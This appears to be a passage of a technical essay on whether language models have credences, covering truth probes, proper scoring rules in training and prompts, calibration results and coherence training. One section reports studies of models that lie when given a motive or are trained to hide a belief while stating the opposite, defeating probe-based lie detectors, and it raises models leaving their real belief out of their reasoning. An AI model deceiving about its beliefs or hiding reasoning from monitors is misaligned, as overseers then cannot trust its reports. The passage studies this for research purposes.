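Levinstein and Herrmann tested two early methods in 2023. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes on statements with known answers, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya". Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes for a model with about 30 billion parameters, and the probes correctly classified 81 to 83% of a set of scientific statements. On negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37 to 41%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and some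 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to only 53 to 60%. The probes had evidently learned something that merely correlates with truth in simple sentences.

The other method, by Collin Burns and colleagues, doesn't require knowing which statements are true. It trains a probe to assign a statement and its negation numbers that add up to 1 and are far from one half. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes met both conditions almost perfectly but were only 50 to 57% accurate. The probe at the network's last layer had learned to detect the word "not", giving an average of 0.97 to sentences without a negation and 0.035 to sentences with one.

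They argue that more coherence checks would not solve the problem. The probability that a claim is both true and widely believed and the probability that it is false or not widely believed also add up to 1. A probe could track whether claims are both true and widely believed, through many logical combinations, without singling out truth. Training on known answers has a related weakness, because researchers can label only settled questions, on which truth and expert opinion nearly always agree.

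Even an accurate probe may not reveal the model's credences. Burns's method doesn't, because it rewards extreme answers. If the probe gives a statement 0.6 and its negation 0.4, its loss is 0.16. Answers of 0.99 and 0.01 would reduce the loss to 0.0001, whatever the model's own confidence. A strictly proper score doesn't reward exaggeration, but the researcher is still scoring the probe rather than the model. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to someone who forecasts stock prices by reversing her uncle's advice, because he is always wrong. Her forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on his opinions, but he believes the opposite.

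The same thing can happen without any reversal. Suppose a network is overconfident, and its activations represent a credence of 0.9 in each of a group of statements, only 70% of which are true. A probe trained with the Brier score would learn to output 0.7 for that group. The scoring rule would have worked as it should, but the probe would have corrected the network's overconfidence instead of reporting its credence.

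Later researchers have addressed some of these criticisms. Herrmann and Levinstein describe work by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who looked for representations of truth that remain consistent across negations and other logical combinations. To test whether the model uses these representations, Marks and Tegmark altered them and checked whether its verdicts changed. But they also found that the pattern for truth sometimes differed between closely related statements, such as positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein count this as weak evidence against uniformity.

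Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, criticized the assumptions behind earlier probes and built one that can classify a statement as true, false or neither. The last category covers statements about invented things, such as a city called Norminsk, about which a model has no basis for a belief.

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) used this probe on 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They measured the probability each model assigned to a statement, both by itself and given another statement that the model didn't reject. A belief is stable to the extent that its probability stays high when such statements are added. For example, a model may assign a high probability to "Oslo is in Norway" but also treat "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, which makes the first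 belief fragile.

They then checked whether the probabilities for pairs of statements were consistent with those for the corresponding conditionals. In every combination of model and subject, at most 0.21% of the pairs were exactly coherent, but the distances from coherence were small. Making a typical pair coherent would require changing each probability by about 0.015 for statements about where cities are, 0.052 for statements about what drugs treat and 0.062 for definitions of words.

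Exact coherence is a strict standard for numbers measured with some error. Coherence also depends on the logic used. Dies and colleagues count a conditional as neither true nor false if its "given" part is false, so the probability that "given x, P" is true can't exceed the probability of P. Ordinary conditional probability can exceed it, as when learning that a card is red raises the probability that it is a heart from 1/4 to 1/2. They also used one probe for plain statements and another for conditionals, so some of the incoherence may come from the probes and not from the model.

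They describe the probe's output as an estimate of how strongly the model supports a statement, not as an observation of a unique latent credence. Their results with other probes support this caution, because stability levels depended on the method even when the ranking of beliefs was similar.

The stability scores have some connection with behavior. Dies and colleagues matched beliefs that had about the same probability but different stability, then challenged the model on each one three times. The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. The effect was statistically clear in only 11, and in one combination the more stable beliefs clearly moved more.

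### When the report and the belief come apart

Behavioral experiments currently give the stronger evidence that capable models have credences. Their results predict answers to new kinds of questions, they need no access to the network, and the researcher can specify the payoffs that turn a credence into a choice. But they depend on the model's cooperation. A model that consistently reported and acted on a credence it did not have would appear to have it.

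Probes could in principle catch such a model. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested whether they do by comparing four lie detectors: two probes, one detector that used the probabilities the model assigned to its next words, and a judge that read the model's written reasoning. When models lied because a prompt gave them a motive, all four detectors worked better on more capable models, across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters.

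Cooney also used 13 models trained to hold a hidden belief while stating the opposite. He confirmed the beliefs by reading the models' reasoning and by checking that they carried over to new tasks. On these models, both probes and the detector based on word probabilities became much less accurate. Only the judge that read the reasoning remained accurate, at 0.82 when lies and honest answers count equally. Part of its success came from how Cooney selected the models, since he could confirm only beliefs that appeared in their written reasoning. He concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

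So the probes did worst on models whose answers differ from their beliefs, the case in which an elicitor would need them most. The elicitor can't fall back on written reasoning either, if a model might learn to omit its real belief from it.

Herrmann and Levinstein require that the model use the representation, which suggests an experiment combining the two kinds of evidence. A researcher could locate the pattern that a probe reads as the probability of kidney disease, alter it, and repeat Smolin and Wilder's 16 questions. If the pattern carries the model's credence, the stated probability, the screening decision and the bets should all shift together, by the amounts expected from a change in a single latent belief. If only the stated probability shifted, the probe would have found something that affects the number the model reports but not the belief it acts on.

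## What does training on a proper scoring rule put into a network?

A scoring rule can serve as a payment or as a training loss. The weather forecaster who pays a Brier penalty already has a credence, and the penalty gives her a reason to announce it. During training, a program computes the penalty for a network's output and adjusts the network's weights so that similar inputs will lead to lower penalties. This changes how the network produces its reports, without the network choosing what to announce. The penalty no longer applies once training ends.

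A reporter is a neural network, or a part of one, trained to answer questions about what is true. Under a strictly proper rule, a forecaster's best report is her credence, but the same mathematics guarantees only that a reporter's best output is a certain frequency.

### Claims that look alike to the network

Suppose a network can't tell 100 claims apart, so it gives the same output x for all of them, and 70 of the claims are true. Its average Brier penalty is

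0.7(1 − x)² + 0.3x².

This is the expected penalty of a forecaster with a credence of 0.7, with the share of true claims in place of her credence. It is lowest at x = 0.7, so training pushes the output toward 0.7, whether the network previously had a credence of 0.9 in these claims, a credence of 0.2, or no belief about them at all.

*ConfTuner* (2025) trains language models to state their confidence by picking from a fixed list of levels. It defines a proper loss in terms of the actual chance that the model's answer is correct, given the question, and not in terms of what the model believes. A loss is proper if the model minimizes it by always picking the level closest to that chance.

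The loss can fall further if the network learns to split the group. Suppose it learns a feature that separates 50 claims that are 90% true from another 50 that are half true. Its average penalty falls from 0.21 to 0.17. A network can keep lowering its loss only by using information about which claims are true, which is one reason to expect training to produce something like belief. But any feature that correlates with truth in the training data can lower the loss, including how technical a claim sounds.

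### Two calibrated answers that add up to 1.1

Suppose the network groups a claim with others that are true 70% of the time, and groups its negation with others that are true 40% of the time. After training, it answers 0.7 and 0.4. Both answers are calibrated, but they add up to 1.1.

This can happen because the second group doesn't contain exactly the negations of the statements in the first. If it did, 30% of its statements would be true and the answers would add up to 1. Here the network has put some of the negations in other groups, perhaps because of their wording.

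For any incoherent pair of answers to a claim and its negation, some coherent pair has a lower total penalty whether or not the claim is true. Here, answers of 0.65 and 0.35 would lower the total by 0.005. But the network can't change its answers to these two inputs alone. It would have to answer 0.65 throughout the first group and 0.35 throughout the second, which would raise the average penalty in each group by 0.0025. Training removes the conflict only if the network learns to recognize the claim and its negation as a pair.

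Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, proves a similar result for language model pretraining, which applies the logarithmic score to the model's prediction of the next token. Suppose two authors each wrote half of the training text. One asserts a claim and writes formally 70% of the time, and the other denies it and writes formally 30% of the time. A network that predicts this text as well as possible gives the claim a probability of 0.7 in a formal context and 0.3 in an informal one. A gambler who buys a ticket on the claim at 0.3 and sells one at 0.7 gains 0.4 for certain. More data from the same two authors would not close this gap, because the network's predictions are already optimal.

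Style is evidence about who is writing, and Dragonevskiy accepts that this makes the network's behavior rational on the training text. But a user who asks a question formally gives the network no evidence about the answer. The numbers are also frequencies of what authors assert, which needn't match how often such claims are true.

### Rewards that include a scoring rule

Developers train reasoning models further with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as a well-founded correct answer, and the model's stated confidence doesn't affect the reward.

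If the model's confidence is the probability with which it picks each option, this reward makes it overconfident. Suppose option A is right 70% of the time and B is right the other 30%. A model that picks A with probability x expects a reward of 0.7x + 0.3(1 − x), which is highest at x = 1. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a simple repair, taken from an open-source imitation of the training behind TypeSafe's Jev. The repair subtracts from the reward the probability the model gave to the option it picked. If that probability is 0.9, picking A gives 0.1 when A is right and −0.9 when it is wrong. The average is −0.2, so training lowers the probability. At 0.7 the average is zero. In expectation, the resulting adjustments are exactly half those that would reduce the Brier score directly.

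In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained models to write an answer and then a confidence in it. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty on the stated confidence. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the best confidence to state is p, and the expected reward is then p − p(1 − p), or p². This grows with p, so the model does best to give the answer most likely to be correct and to state that answer's probability accurately.

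The reward needs both parts because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could give an answer that is certain to be wrong, state a confidence of 0 and receive no penalty. Adding the reward for correctness fixes this for the Brier score but not for the logarithmic score, whose penalties have no upper limit. With the logarithmic score, an answer that has a 60% chance of being correct and a stated confidence of 60% has an expected reward of about −0.07, while a certainly wrong answer with a confidence of 0 gets 0.

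The main experiment used a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, the researchers had removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs, so that the model would often have good reason for doubt. They measured calibration error by sorting answers into ten bands of stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. The table also shows average results on six other sets of questions, which the model had not trained on.

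| Training | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a separate network stating the confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

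On the trained task, the Brier penalty almost eliminated the calibration error with little loss of accuracy. On other tasks, it halved the untrained model's error to 0.21, which is still large, while rewarding correctness alone increased the error. In a second experiment, on mathematics problems, the error with the Brier penalty was 0.10 on the trained subject and 0.25 elsewhere, compared with 0.26 and 0.49 when only correctness was rewarded.

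Damani and colleagues also sampled several answers to the same question and added up the model's confidence in each distinct answer. Since at most one could be right, the sum should not exceed 1. It stayed close to 1 on the trained task. On unfamiliar tasks it exceeded 1, but by less than after training on correctness alone.

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on trivia questions using the logarithmic score, capped to avoid infinite penalties. They had the model answer first and trained only the confidence that followed, so it had no incentive to make deliberate mistakes. For comparison, they also trained a probe to read the confidence from the model's activations.

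| Questions | Calibration error, untrained | Calibration error, trained with the logarithmic score | Calibration error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (trained task) | 0.346 | 0.023 | 0.019 |
| Medical exams | 0.448 | 0.115 | 0.210 |
| Common sense | 0.282 | 0.293 | 0.482 |

The model's calibration improved on the medical questions but not on the common-sense ones. On the common-sense questions, its stated confidence still became a better guide to which answers were right. The chance that a right answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

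The trained confidence also depends on how answers are graded. On the trivia questions, an answer counted as correct if it shared enough words with an accepted one, so a confidence of 0.7 means a 70% chance of passing that check. All these experiments use questions with known answers. It remains open whether the same honesty would carry over to questions that nobody ever resolves.

A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), keeps the same reward but also uses the confidence that a model expresses while reasoning. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) defines a score for the probability of success that an agent reports at each step of a multi-step task. The paper uses this score to evaluate agents, not to train them. The target at each step is the share of runs that would succeed if the agent were restarted many times from that point, which the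 paper explicitly distinguishes from the agent's own confidence. A weighted sum of the scores at every step is strictly proper for the whole series of reports.

If the evaluator counts a run that runs out of steps as a failure, the best report is the probability of success within the step limit. Suppose that, from some point, 60% of runs would succeed within the limit and another 10% would succeed if they could continue. The best report is then 0.6, although the agent's chance of eventual success is 0.7.

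### Telling a model that it will be scored

Announcing a scoring rule in a prompt is closer to using the rule to pay a forecaster than to training on it, because the model's weights don't change. A model that already reports its credence honestly has no reason to change its answer.

Of the models Yamin and colleagues tested this way, only Llama 4 Scout reacted strongly. Its answers typically moved by 0.22, while repeating the original question moved them by about 0.10.

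*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) found bigger effects in an experiment on whether models discount information according to who provides it. A model has to guess which of two urns a chip came from. Another participant draws a chip from the same urn and reports its color, and the model must give the probability that the report is true. The reports are true 80% of the time, but the model isn't told this.

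Without scoring, the smaller of two OpenAI models, at low reasoning effort, gave an average answer of 0.81. When the researchers told it that a quadratic rule would score its answers, it answered exactly 0.5 in at least 97% of first rounds and stayed there for all twelve rounds. This made its score worse, because a report of 0.5 always gets a Brier penalty of 0.25, while a report of 0.81 has an expected penalty of about 0.16. Like the students who stayed at one half in the experiment by Danz and colleagues, the model settled on the one report that gets the same penalty whatever the outcome, though we can't tell whether that was the reason.

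Reactions varied among the other models. The larger OpenAI model and Claude Sonnet 5 also gave 0.5 in most first rounds once they were told about the scoring. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved the other way. Its share of 0.5 answers fell from between 50 and 90%, depending on the description of the participant, to between 10 and 27%. Claude Opus 5 didn't change. It is hard to see all of these answers as truthful reports of a belief that the model held both before and after the announcement. The mention of scoring may have worked as a hint about how cautious to be.

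When the researchers also revealed after each round whether the report had been true, the smaller OpenAI model's average answer rose from 0.51 to 0.76. Arnold and colleagues attribute the improvement to the combination of scoring and evidence. But they didn't test a version that revealed the truth without scoring, so the evidence alone may explain it.

Rewards that exist only in the prompt seem to do little for accuracy. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) had models bet a fictional currency on their answers. Accuracy rose slightly, but the increase could be due to chance. However, bet size did help predict which answers were right. Answers backed by at least 40,000 coins were right about 99% of the time, while those with tiny bets were much less reliable.

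### Training against a gambler

If scoring answers one at a time doesn't make them coherent, training could penalize incoherence directly. In September 2026, Dragonevskiy proposed adding a gambler to the training and including its guaranteed profit in the loss. The gambler looks for small Dutch books, such as a pair of bets on a claim and its negation, or on the same claim in two question formats. Restricting it to a few claims at a time keeps the problem manageable, since checking the coherence of a long list is NP-complete.

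The first experiment used a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. All versions trained on facts with known answers, and one also trained against the gambler. In that version, the gambler's profit from claims and their negations fell almost to zero. But in two of four runs, the model became coherent in a way that meant its answers no longer tracked the truth. It could do this by giving every claim a probability of 0.5, or by giving extreme answers that agreed with one another but not with the facts. Accuracy on new facts averaged 79% with the gambler and 86% without it.

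The second experiment added a Brier penalty on the gambler's claims whose truth was known. The table shows the guaranteed profit for a total stake of 1, averaged over ten runs for the versions with and without the gambler.

| Training | Profit from a claim and its negation | Profit from two question formats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and Brier penalty | 0.118 | 0.137 |
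| Facts, Brier penalty and gambler | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

The second row supports the example of the two groups. Training on the facts used the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper, and raised accuracy from 55% to 83% without making the model more coherent. The Brier penalty did help with negations, because it gave the model the truth value of both the claim and its negation, but only the gambler reduced conflicts between formats.

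The added coherence did little to make the model more truthful. Accuracy on new facts was 84.8% with the gambler and 83.2% without, a difference smaller than the usual variation between runs. A second model, Phi-3.5-mini, improved more, from 77.6% to 82.2%. Dragonevskiy states that the method does not correct factual hallucinations, because the gambler cannot exploit false beliefs that are consistent with each other, such as those of a consistent flat-earther. Any knowledge has to come from the answers in the training data.

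He also replaced the untrained model's answers with the nearest coherent ones. Accuracy on claims and their negations rose from 53% to 61%, but accuracy on pairs of paraphrases fell from 50% to 47%. The dominance theorem guarantees that the coherent answers have a lower total Brier penalty, but not that more of them will be on the right side of one half.

At 7 billion parameters, the same settings caused one run in four to collapse. The untrained Qwen model of that size was already almost perfectly coherent on most tests, but mainly because nearly all its answers were close to 0 or 1. This exposes a weakness in the measure, since a model that assigns 1 to a claim and 0 to its negation passes the test even if the claim is false.

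### A usable belief or a calibrated output?

Training on a proper scoring rule may give a network a belief that it also uses to make decisions, or it may only teach the network to produce the right number when asked for a probability.

The first evidence for belief is that calibration transfers to new tasks. After training on trivia questions, the Llama model also became better calibrated on medical exams, which should not happen if it had merely memorized which kinds of trivia questions it gets wrong. Bani-Harouni and colleagues think the model already had information about its own accuracy and learned through training to express it. Damani and colleagues suggest that a model that produces both the answer and the confidence can use the same internal representations for both, which would help explain why its calibration carries over to new tasks.

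However, the third row of their table shows that the confidence need not come from the model that answers. The separate network was given the question and the other model's reasoning and answer, and it was nearly as well calibrated. It could have learned what mistakes look like even if the answering model had no doubts. The failure on common-sense questions and the rival answers whose confidences add up to more than 1 also suggest that training produces a skill specific to certain kinds of questions.

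Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested the two accounts more directly by training models on probabilities and checking their decisions. Each problem in their benchmark includes enough data to calculate the correct probability and gives the loss from each possible mistake. They split the loss from a bad decision into the loss from acting on the model's stated probability and the further loss or gain from departing from that probability.

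Suppose a patient has a disease with probability 0.3, and the loss is 4 for missing a case and 1 for screening a healthy person. The expected loss is then 0.7 with screening and 1.2 without. If the model reports a probability of 0.1, acting on that report would mean not screening, which raises the expected loss by 0.5. If the model screens anyway, it makes a better decision than the one its report supports, as would happen if the decision relied on a different belief from the one reported.

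Sun and colleagues found that rewarding only accurate probabilities improved the stated probabilities but not necessarily the decisions, while rewarding only good decisions improved the decisions but not the probabilities. Rewarding both improved both, but the gains depended on using the same question format in training and testing. This falls short of belief in the interpretationist's sense, which is supposed to explain both reports and decisions however the question is asked.

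These results don't rule out that a model acquires an accurate belief from training and still decides badly because it handles the costs poorly. Even when given the probability, GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning chose the best action only 87 to 90% of the time.

Models that state useful probabilities often ignore the stakes. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) let models decline to answer and varied the penalty for mistakes. The models' stated confidence was informative, but they declined about as often under heavy penalties as under light ones. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026), models that could consult an expert did so even when this guaranteed a lower score.

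A reported confidence can also guide decisions without being accurate. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) asked models for an answer and a confidence, and later let them commit to the answer or withdraw it. According to its title, confidence was more closely related to that decision than to whether the answer was right. A model could fit this pattern while ignoring the penalty for mistakes, by withdrawing every answer below a fixed level of confidence. Its confidence would have a stronger claim to be a belief than a perfectly calibrated number that plays no part in its decisions.

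An experiment could separate the two accounts by starting with a model that is overconfident in both its reports and its bets. Suppose it reports 0.9 for a group of claims of which 70% are true, and accepts bets on them at a price of 0.8. The researcher trains only its reports, using the Brier score, until it reports 0.7, then offers the same bets again. If the model now refuses them, training has changed something that both its reports and its bets depend on. If it still accepts them, it has learned to report 0.7 while betting as it did before.
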